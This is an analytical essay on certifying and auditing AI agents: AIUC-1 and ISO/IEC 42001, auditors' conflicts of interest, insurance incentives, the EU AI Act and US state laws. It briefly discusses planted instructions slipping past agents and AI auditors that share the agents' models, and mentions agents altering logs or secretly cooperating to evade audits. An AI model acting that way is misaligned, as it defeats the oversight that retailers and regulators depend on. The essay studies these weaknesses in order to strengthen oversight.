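If the refund vendor rents its language model, the host may change the model or its safety filters without changing the model's name. The vendor can't arrange a test before an update it doesn't know about. The UL Solutions terms also require it to report a material change to a model before deployment. Under a literal reading, the vendor could lose its certificate because it would learn of the change only afterwards.

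Some hosts offer dated versions of a model that they promise not to change. The vendor can choose one, record it on the certificate and test the next version before switching. This works until the host retires the old version, and in the meantime the vendor may miss security improvements.

The vendor could also require the host, by contract, to announce updates. AIUC-1's requirement E006 calls for checks on model suppliers and lists data handling, security and compliance as possible criteria, but not notice of updates. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC does include suppliers' duties to announce changes in its example of an evidence package, and it asks authorities and industry to work towards consistent notices. Common rules would particularly help small vendors, which probably can't negotiate special terms with a large AI company.

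If the vendor runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for use, it controls the updates. It can also compare hashes of the model file to make sure nobody has altered it. AIUC-1 mentions such checks among its optional controls. A vendor that uses a hosted model can't run them because it doesn't have the file.

The vendor can check for unannounced changes by running the same tests every day, but a small test detects only large changes. If a new model failed 5% of independent runs, 100 runs would almost certainly include a failure. If it failed 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing a failure in 100 runs would be only about 39%, even though a 0.5% failure rate is still too high for the refund requirement.

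Controls outside the model, such as the payment service's refund limit, are less exposed to this problem. A certificate could therefore have two parts, one covering the agent's judgement and the other covering the payment service. After an unannounced model update, the certifier would suspend the first part until a retest, while the second would remain valid.

### Certificates from different quarters

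The standard also changes, because AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. Certificates last a year, so valid ones could be based on up to five releases at once, unless AIUC makes holders move to each new release. Two vendors with identical agents might then get different results. For example, if AIUC made human approval of large payments mandatory in October, a refund agent without it could have passed in September but would fail in November.

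In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged requirement E007, on approving system changes, into E004, and E014, on transparency reports, into E017. A buyer who counted requirements might conclude that the newer certificate covered less, although a merger alone does not remove any coverage. AIUC publishes a history of changes, but it is useful only to a buyer who knows which release the auditor used.

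Frequent revision helps an agent standard keep up with new attacks, which can appear within weeks. ISO and IEC took 17 years to replace their guidance for writers of requirements, and an agent standard left unchanged for that long would be useless. But frequent revision also means that "AIUC-1 certified" has no fixed meaning.

When a standard is revised, UL Solutions sets a date after which customers may no longer use their old certificates, though they may be able to continue if they pass any further assessment it requires. AIUC could do the same for revisions that make its standard stricter, and keep existing certificates valid when a revision only corrects wording. The release date should appear on the badge as well as in the audit report.

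### No public record of a withdrawn certificate

As of early October 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a certifier suspending or withdrawing an AI agent's certificate, or of a certified agent being involved in an incident. This is weak evidence that certified agents are safe, because the certificates are new, news reports of a failure may not mention that the agent had one, and a certifier could withdraw a certificate without announcing it.

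A retailer can ask the certifier whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid, but it has to think to ask. The UL Solutions terms require a customer to stop using an invalid certificate but don't mention a public register. AIUC has a public registry of its standard's requirements and controls, but its submission doesn't describe one showing each certificate's status.

Buyers therefore depend largely on what vendors publish. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found on 27 August that Cursor had added AIUC-1 and two ISO/IEC certificates to its security page. Cursor offers the certificates and reports on request. If Cursor later removed AIUC-1 from the page, this kind of tracking would reveal the change, but readers wouldn't know whether the certificate had expired, Cursor had given it up or AIUC had withdrawn it.

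A public register could answer that question. For each certificate, it should list the agent and its version, the release of the standard, the date of the last outside test and the current status, with a reason for any suspension or withdrawal. It should keep withdrawn certificates visible, so that a retailer can find out whether the refund agent was certified on the day it made an improper payment. Until such a register exists, the retailer's contract can require the vendor to report any suspension within a few days.

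## Who checks the certifiers

The retailer could use a public register to confirm that the refund agent's certificate is valid, but not that the certifier did its work properly. A certifier that runs too few tests or overlooks a failure can issue the same certificate as a careful one. In most established schemes, an accreditation body checks certifiers for such faults, but no outside accreditation body oversees AIUC-1.

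### Accreditation in practice

ISO and IEC wrote the ISO/IEC 42001 standard together but don't issue certificates. The firm Schellman audits vendors against the standard and decides whether to certify them. ANAB, an American accreditation body, assesses Schellman by reading its procedures and files, checking its auditors' qualifications and watching some of them at work. ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from selling the certification services they oversee, so ANAB can't win clients from Schellman by being more lenient.

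The refund vendor still pays Schellman, and Schellman pays ANAB. But ANAB gains nothing when a particular vendor passes, and Schellman could lose its accreditation if ANAB found that it certified carelessly. The main weakness is that ANAB's assessors see only a sample of the audits.

Accreditation also covers only the activities that the accreditation body has assessed. Schellman (2026) describes itself as the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and, separately, as the first "authorized" auditor of AIUC-1. AIUC approved Schellman's work on agents, but some descriptions of AIUC-1 wrongly imply that ANAB did too.

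Sensiba, which had held provisional status, announced in November that it was now a "fully accredited" AIUC-1 assessor (Sensiba, 2026). A scheme owner may approve its own auditors, so "accredited" isn't wrong, but as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the approval rests on AIUC's authority alone.

### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance on certified agents. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained the business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host disclosed that he had invested in AIUC. The agent's developer pays AIUC a yearly fee, which the founders broadly agreed starts at five figures in dollars and can reach six.

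AIUC can end up judging safeguards that it helped to build, because it helps vendors close gaps before certification. The amount of help varies widely. Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer needed only a handful of hours of engineering work, but that AIUC worked closely with a customer that had two or three employees to put the required security measures in place and fix problems the tests had found.

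Certified vendors also influence the standard. According to Dattani, they tell AIUC which safeguards work for them, and AIUC considers their advice, along with that of researchers and large buyers, when it revises the standard each quarter. Companies sit on ISO committees too, and their practical knowledge is valuable. But vendors have an incentive to recommend safeguards they already have.

Combining these roles has some advantages. AIUC can turn a failure found in testing into a new requirement within months, and its tests give insurers data they would otherwise lack. The combination also has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which Kvist cites as a model. American insurers funded it, and it both wrote safety standards for electrical products and tested products against them.

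### The conflict of interest

The security researcher Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser relays, sees a conflict of interest at every step of AIUC's process, from writing the standard to selling insurance. Suppose testers obtain 35 improper refunds in 500 attempts, as in the earlier example. AIUC writes the standard, so it decides whether to set a limit on such failures. It also decides how hard to attack the agent during testing and whether 35 failures are acceptable for certification. If it refuses the certificate, it may lose the vendor's fee and a buyer for its insurance.

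Zeltser adds that the auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses among them and they compete for repeat business. He says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant, and has no conflicts of interest. That may be true of its staff, but the firm still has a reason to please vendors, because they can replace it.

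Zeltser's closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. AIUC has no direct competitor for its certificate, which protects it from that pressure for now, though vendors can go without a certificate.

AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies because AIUC also sells insurance. In The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist says Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. He told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. AIUC would then have a reason to fail a dangerous refund agent even if the vendor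 wanted it to pass.

This is a serious reply, and stronger than a promise to be careful. How well it answers the objection depends on how much AIUC would lose, how much the policies cover and how soon anyone would claim on them.

### How much AIUC can lose

AIUC doesn't pay the claims. Dattani said it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers. He said AIUC preferred this to having its own balance sheet. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on those policies, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its income. The insurance adviser Joerg Proeve reports in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that AIUC now works through Lloyd's of London, and that Beazley, an established insurer, backs the policies.

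Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 vendors each pay AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and pay the insurer $40,000 for a policy. AIUC earns $2.5 million from certification. The insurer collects $2 million, pays $1 million in claims and, ignoring its other costs, gives AIUC a fifth of what is left, or $200,000. If a more lenient test attracted ten more vendors, AIUC would earn another $500,000 in fees. If claims then used up all the premiums, AIUC would lose the $200,000 but still be $300,000 better off. Its direct loss would be the same if claims reached $20 million, because the insurer would pay them.

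AIUC hasn't published its actual terms, and a larger commission with smaller fees could reverse the result. Kvist also says AIUC faces a harsher penalty, because insurers would stop working with it after large losses and it would go out of business. That threat is real, but it takes effect only once the insurers notice.

The policies also expose AIUC to losses only on agents whose vendors buy the insurance. ElevenLabs was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), and there seems to be no public count of the others. If the refund vendor takes the certificate but not the insurance, AIUC loses no commission from a lax test. A lax test would also cost AIUC nothing if the agent wrongly refused thousands of small refunds and no customer sued.

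Policy limits reduce the penalty further, although they mainly protect the insurer. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. Atrium, an insurer at Lloyd's, says AIUC's competitor Testudo offers cover of up to $9.25 million per customer. Fifty million dollars would probably cover any loss the refund agent could cause at one retailer. It might not be enough if the vendor had installed the agent at a thousand retailers and one planted instruction worked on all of them.

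### How soon claims would appear

Claims can penalize lax certification only after they arrive, and Proeve says AI liability claims are still sparse. An insurer with few policies will also see few claims, even if the certifier is lax. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of a claim per year after careful certification and a 6% chance after lax certification. With 20 policies, the chance of a year without claims is 67% under the careful certifier and 29% under the lax one. An insurer would need several years, or many more policies, to tell them apart.

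In the meantime, other insurance policies may cover the losses. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) summarises a report by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which finds that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that don't mention AI. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. If the figure is roughly right, it weakens AIUC's argument, because the cost of a bad certificate could fall on an insurer that has no dealings with AIUC.

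Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. It also expects disputes over fault. For example, a retailer might blame its refund vendor, which might answer that the retailer had set the approval limit wrongly. Until that dispute is settled, an insurer can learn little from the claim about the quality of the certificate.

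Cyber insurance gives some idea of how such a market develops. Proeve recalls that insurers asked applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. By his rough account, half of those who ticked "yes" hadn't set it up properly. The insurers paid claims from their own funds, yet they accepted these answers for years, until a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 forced them to check. AIUC starts from a better position because it tests agents before anyone sells a policy, but a financial stake evidently doesn't guarantee careful checks while claims are rare.

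It is also unclear whether insurers can price the difference between good and bad agents. Dattani says insurers can feed AIUC's test results into their pricing models. Proeve has seen no public demonstration linking test results to the frequency and size of losses, and quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's view that current evaluation methods are "not fit for that purpose". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also says the necessary loss data is missing, and proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

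AIUC's stake in the insurance policies is a reason to trust it somewhat more than a certifier with no stake, but it does not replace outside oversight. AIUC could earn more trust by paying a fixed share of every claim and publishing that share. It could also let another body approve its auditors and repeat some of its tests.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

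The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary).

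The researchers changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show how much each change achieved. Auditors of AI agents may also behave better than Gujarat's did, since large firms have reputations to protect. But the same changes would be easy to copy. Vendors could pay into a common fund, which would assign Schellman, Sensiba or BSI at random, and a second laboratory could repeat a tenth of AIUC's tests without warning.

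### Seals on untrustworthy websites

Lax certification can also attract untrustworthy customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. He compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked for spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

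TRUSTe's seal probably didn't make these sites worse. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a well-known site customers already trust, and it can get one if the certifier checks very little. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did better. SiteAdvisor also measured something different from what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still distribute harmful software. Visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to make that distinction.

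AIUC attacks each agent before certifying it, which should deter the worst vendors much more than a review of their privacy policies would. To check this, someone would have to compare incidents involving certified and uncertified agents of the same kind, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Three grades of independence

Ownership and payment are the usual tests of an auditor's independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that these tests are not enough when the auditor uses AI, because an AI auditor can share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, the last of which, for records, was described earlier.

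| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and host | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the vendor or host controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the vendor pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with outside checkpoints |
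| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned components, and a separate route to the data | Records from a protected environment that proves which code ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's account of its actions, the audit gets 0. The lowest grade decides because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point; a vendor that can rewrite the records, for example, doesn't need to corrupt the auditor.

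AIUC would get 2 for control, because vendors pay it. It could get 3 if the insurer appointed and paid it instead, which would also be closer to the history Kvist cites, in which insurers funded the inspectors. If either AIUC or the vendor didn't disclose which models they used, the grade for shared components could be at most 1. A certificate that relied on the vendor's screenshots would also get no more than 1, however independent the auditor was.

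An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, which is a crude summary. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has a lower overall grade than an audit with three 2s, but it finds and reports 52% of the kind of fault it handles worst, compared with 46% for the other audit. Averaged over all four kinds of fault, the two audits do about equally well. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to publish all three grades. They also acknowledge that a 2 on one scale may not be worth as much as a 2 on another.

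### Why more auditors of the same kind don't help

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors that it should notice, and misses 100. Suppose also that 90 of those 100 come from components it shares with its AI auditor, such as a language model that doesn't recognise a certain planted instruction, so the auditor misses all 90 too. The auditor catches about 9.9 of the other ten on average, since they arose independently.

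The vendor could add a second auditor built on the same model, or a hundred, but together they could never catch more than ten. Ghanem and Al-Bander write this as:

share of faults that escape = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Here γ (gamma) is the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, q is the probability that one reviewer misses it for some other reason, and k is the number of reviewers, including the agent. In the example, γ is 0.09 and q is about 0.011. As k grows, q^k shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same, so at least 9% of faults escape however many auditors the vendor adds. A single auditor that shares nothing with the agent, and independently misses 10% of faults, would reduce the share that escapes to 1%.

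Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine a company whose internal audit team checks a procurement agent with a second agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, so it reports 5.9% of the missed faults (0.6 × 9.9%).

The 5.9% applies to only two of the four kinds of fault, planted instructions and duplicate invoices. The audit finds none of the other two, altered logs and secret cooperation between the two agents, because the model is built on the assumption that ordinary logs can't reveal them. The figure also excludes the human team's own checks.

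Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% share of common failures and the 60% reporting rate, so their result is not a measurement. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%.

The Gujarat trial suggests that they are also optimistic in assuming that an outside firm paid by the vendor reports 90% of the faults it catches. Auditors paid by the plants reported violations at 7% of plants when the true figure was 59%, so they disclosed at most about 12% of them. In the model, an outside firm with a different AI system and the best records finds and reports 77% of the hardest faults. With a reporting rate of 12%, this falls to about 10%. Agent auditors may be far more honest, but the example shows that technical independence is worth little if the auditor doesn't report the faults it finds.

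The floor of 9% is also uncertain, because it assumes that some faults defeat every auditor on the same model. If faults instead differ only in difficulty, a large enough panel would catch nearly all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted both explanations to the study in which nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. With nine reviewers, 4.6% of faults escape under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second. Data on pairs of judges can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to test panels of at least three.

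Even auditors that share no components can make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. For the refund agent, it would therefore help to check amounts and dates with simple fixed rules as well as with another company's language model.

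Certifiers will need to disclose more about their tools as they automate their work. Fieldguide (2026) says its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, and the platform's own AI agents hold an AIUC-1 certificate. If an auditor used an AI tool built on the same model as the refund agent, both could miss the same planted instruction. The certificate should name the models behind the agent and the audit tool, or at least state whether they belong to the same family.

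### What auditors need to see

An independent auditor can still miss a fault because the vendor denies it access. Cyber insurers can learn something about a company by scanning its public systems for weaknesses. Proeve says this kind of outside assessment doesn't work for AI agents. An outsider who chats with the refund agent could learn how it responds to planted instructions, but not how much it may pay, which data it can read or when it needs approval.

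Besides the outside records, the auditor therefore needs the agent's settings from the live system, a copy of the agent to test with attacks, and permission to interview the staff who approve refunds. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research that found that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

The model itself is harder to audit, because a refund vendor that rents its language model can't show the auditor the trained parameters or the training data. The auditor doesn't need them to check a claim about payments if an outside limit controls those payments. But the auditor would need the model developer's help to check a claim that the model has no hidden tendency to favour certain customers.

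*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the companies that build the most capable models. It proposes that auditors have deep but secure access to non-public information, and it defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how rigorous an audit was. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A similar label on agent certificates would help a retailer tell whether the auditor had spent three days reading documents or had monitored payments all year. The label would have to appear beside the independence grades, since an auditor with excellent access may still depend on the vendor for its fees.

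Access is useless to auditors who can't interpret what they see. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an accreditation body can check a certifier's qualifications against published minimums, while AIUC itself decides who is qualified to certify against AIUC-1. Qualifications also don't show how well an auditor's software works. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a UK Financial Reporting Council review that found none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. An accreditation body could test this directly by giving the auditor an agent with known faults and counting how many the auditor finds and how many false alarms it raises.

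Vendors may also resist giving access to a certifier that sells insurance. Proeve says policyholders already hesitate to share internal data because an insurer might use it against them in a claim dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look for weaknesses, since they may be liable if they find one and do nothing. If AIUC's testers found that the refund agent's approval step sometimes failed, the vendor might worry about its premium as well as its certificate. AIUC could reduce that worry by stating in its contracts which findings it passes to the insurer and whether the insurer may use them to refuse a claim.

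## When the law requires or rewards certification

The refund vendor sought its certificates voluntarily, to win over retailers. A law could instead require an outside check before an agent can be sold, or give certified firms an advantage in court. Few laws do either for agents so far. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for some agents but lets most of their providers assess themselves, while new laws in California and Illinois concern auditors and the developers of the largest models.

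### The European route

The AI Act sets broad duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, and cites the finished documents in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume the system meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance another way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider this presumption.

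Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment before a system goes on sale:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

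A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated for this work. Most high-risk agents will probably fall into the middle row, so a recruitment agent that screens thousands of applicants can go on sale on its provider's own declaration. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party statement, not a certification. The provider must still keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect, and it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover if it neglects its duties.

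An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

### When an agent is high-risk

Nannini and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor the draft standards define "agent" as a legal category. The legislature chose to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture, and an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. How the Act applies to an agent depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect.

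On this basis the refund agent is not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and data protection among the rules for customer-service agents, so the vendor must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the retailer then connects a new tool and lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent is assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, so the retailer would become responsible for the assessment, perhaps without realising it.

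Recruitment agents are high-risk if they screen or rank candidates. One that only books interviews may qualify for an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but that exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk, although it may come under the EU's separate law on the cyber security of digital products.

The Act has separate rules for the language model inside an agent. If the recruitment vendor rents its model, the model's developer has duties under one chapter of the Act and the vendor has duties under another. The developer's compliance therefore doesn't show that the vendor's agent complies.

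### From Article 12 to a logging standard

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) follow its operation. The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. An auditor could check a log against that list in minutes, but no such list exists for recruitment or credit agents.

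The draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to fill this gap by having the provider use risk management to choose what to record. Two providers could then keep different records. One recruitment agent might log each rejected candidate and the reason, while another might log only the number of rejections per day. An auditor could investigate an applicant's complaint with the first log but not with the second.

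Article 12 also does not require a second system to record the same actions. As Ghanem and Al-Bander stress, an unaltered record may still be incomplete.

The Act also generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. If an auditor arrives in September to check the period from January to June, companies may already have legally deleted the logs from January and February. A certification scheme would need a longer minimum retention period.

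### From Article 14 to an oversight standard

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, resist automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

These powers suit a system that makes a recommendation and waits for a human decision. An agent, though, may take thirty steps between two human decisions. If a recruitment agent has already emailed rejections to 400 applicants, the overseer can't usefully disregard the output, and stopping the agent only protects later applicants. The article doesn't specify which actions need approval beforehand or how quickly the system must stop.

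The public knows less about the draft's rules on oversight than about its rules on logging. Most of the drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, so they reasoned from the Act. They argue that a standard putting Article 14 into practice for systems that act in many steps must address the oversight gap this autonomy creates. That is a sensible view of what the standard should contain, but it doesn't show what the drafters wrote. A useful clause might require approval before any action that the deployer can't reverse within a day, and a stop within five seconds.

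### The state of the draft standards

| Draft | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry completed in January 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | "Under approval" at the end of September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 |
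| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Working draft in early 2026 |

The working drafts may have advanced since then. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the set by the end of 2026 and decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. None of the five seems to have been cited in the Official Journal by early October, so none yet gives a presumption of conformity.

There is also no public evidence that any of them sets a measurable threshold for agents, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions. prEN 18286 is unlikely to include one because it concerns how the provider runs its business. The risk-management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, but a system with almost any degree of autonomy could meet that requirement. Nannini and colleagues report that the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution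 as a risk. Identifying that risk does not set a limit on how often a test attack may succeed.

The Future Society, a think tank, predicts in a report that the standards will fall short on agents. The European Commission's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. Until it does, providers have to work out for themselves what the duties mean for a system that calls tools, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree with their interpretation.

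### How a substantial modification reopens the assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

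Suppose the provider of a recruitment agent plans monthly model updates. Its assessment allows an update if the new version wrongly rejects at most 3% of the suitable candidates in a fixed test set. February's update wrongly rejects 2.4%, so it is a planned change and the assessment remains valid. In March the provider adds a tool that sends rejections without human review. This change affects oversight and the assessment did not plan for it, so the provider must repeat the assessment. The provider would also have to repeat it if it began selling the agent for choosing whom to dismiss.

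For the same reason, the definition rewards providers that plan broadly. A provider that wrote only "the model and tools may change" in the original file might claim to have foreseen every change. Planned changes need stated limits, like the 3% above, so that an auditor can tell which changes fall outside them. Because this provider assesses itself, a repeated assessment may not involve anyone from outside.

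Agents can also change without an update. A recruitment agent with a memory might learn which candidates managers prefer and gradually rank others lower. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace such drift. The provider could trace it by keeping dated copies of the memory and running the same test set every week, but this works only if the test set includes the kinds of candidate the agent has begun to rank lower.

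### California, Illinois and the White House

Two California laws, an Illinois law and a voluntary federal accord all deal with AI audits, but none requires the vendor of a deployed agent to get a certificate.

| Instrument | Object of the audit | Criteria | Auditor | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Any AI system or model whose owner volunteers | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies to the state | An independent verification organisation that the state designates | A court may consider the audit, but it doesn't settle the case |
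| California AB 1405 | Controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | A registered auditor, from 2029 | Unregistered auditors may not sell such audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer, every year from 2028 | The law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework | An independent third party with relevant expertise | The developer must publish the report; the state can seek penalties for certain breaches of the law |
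| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None seem to be public | An external auditor | None |

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider at least an applicant's technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay a verification organisation at market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or doesn't follow appropriate standards.

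SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire such an organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The refund vendor could volunteer, since the law covers AI systems as well as models. But the state designates auditors without prescribing what an agent must achieve, so two auditors could test the refund agent differently and set different limits. The agency must convene working groups on standards, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the groups might eventually agree on common limits.

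AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An AIUC-1 audit tests compliance with a private standard, so it would probably fall outside AB 1405 unless a state law required the same controls.

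A registered auditor's report must disclose anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence, which should stop the auditor from treating a lost log as a pass. Where appropriate, the report must also describe how to fix each deficiency. ISO/IEC 17021-1, by contrast, forbids auditors to suggest solutions, so a firm that performs both kinds of audit for one client will need to keep the two audits separate. AB 1405 guards against the same conflict of interest by barring auditors from evaluating work that they materially designed or carried out. Accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards.

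An auditor that violates AB 1405 can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Registration is not an endorsement by the state. Like accreditation, it gives the public some information about the auditor. But an auditor registers by supplying information about itself and its methods, and the law doesn't require the state to observe its work.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

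Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The refund vendor rents its model, so the law doesn't apply to the vendor, though it may well apply to the model's developer.

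Even then, the audit would cover how the developer manages catastrophic risks, not improper refunds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If the same trick cost a thousand retailers $100,000 each, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the property damage threshold.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. Because the developer defines the framework's thresholds, it could set lenient ones, follow them and get a good report. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness when a vendor chooses its own targets. Two auditors could also disagree about whether a developer that skipped one of twelve planned assessments had "substantially" complied.

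The rules on independence and access are stricter. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it may restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises, which will make it harder for anyone to check their reasoning afterwards. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

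A developer doesn't need a favourable audit report to keep its model on the market. Morrison Foerster explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, such as making false statements or departing from its framework. A critical report could supply evidence of a violation. Members of the public can't sue under the law.

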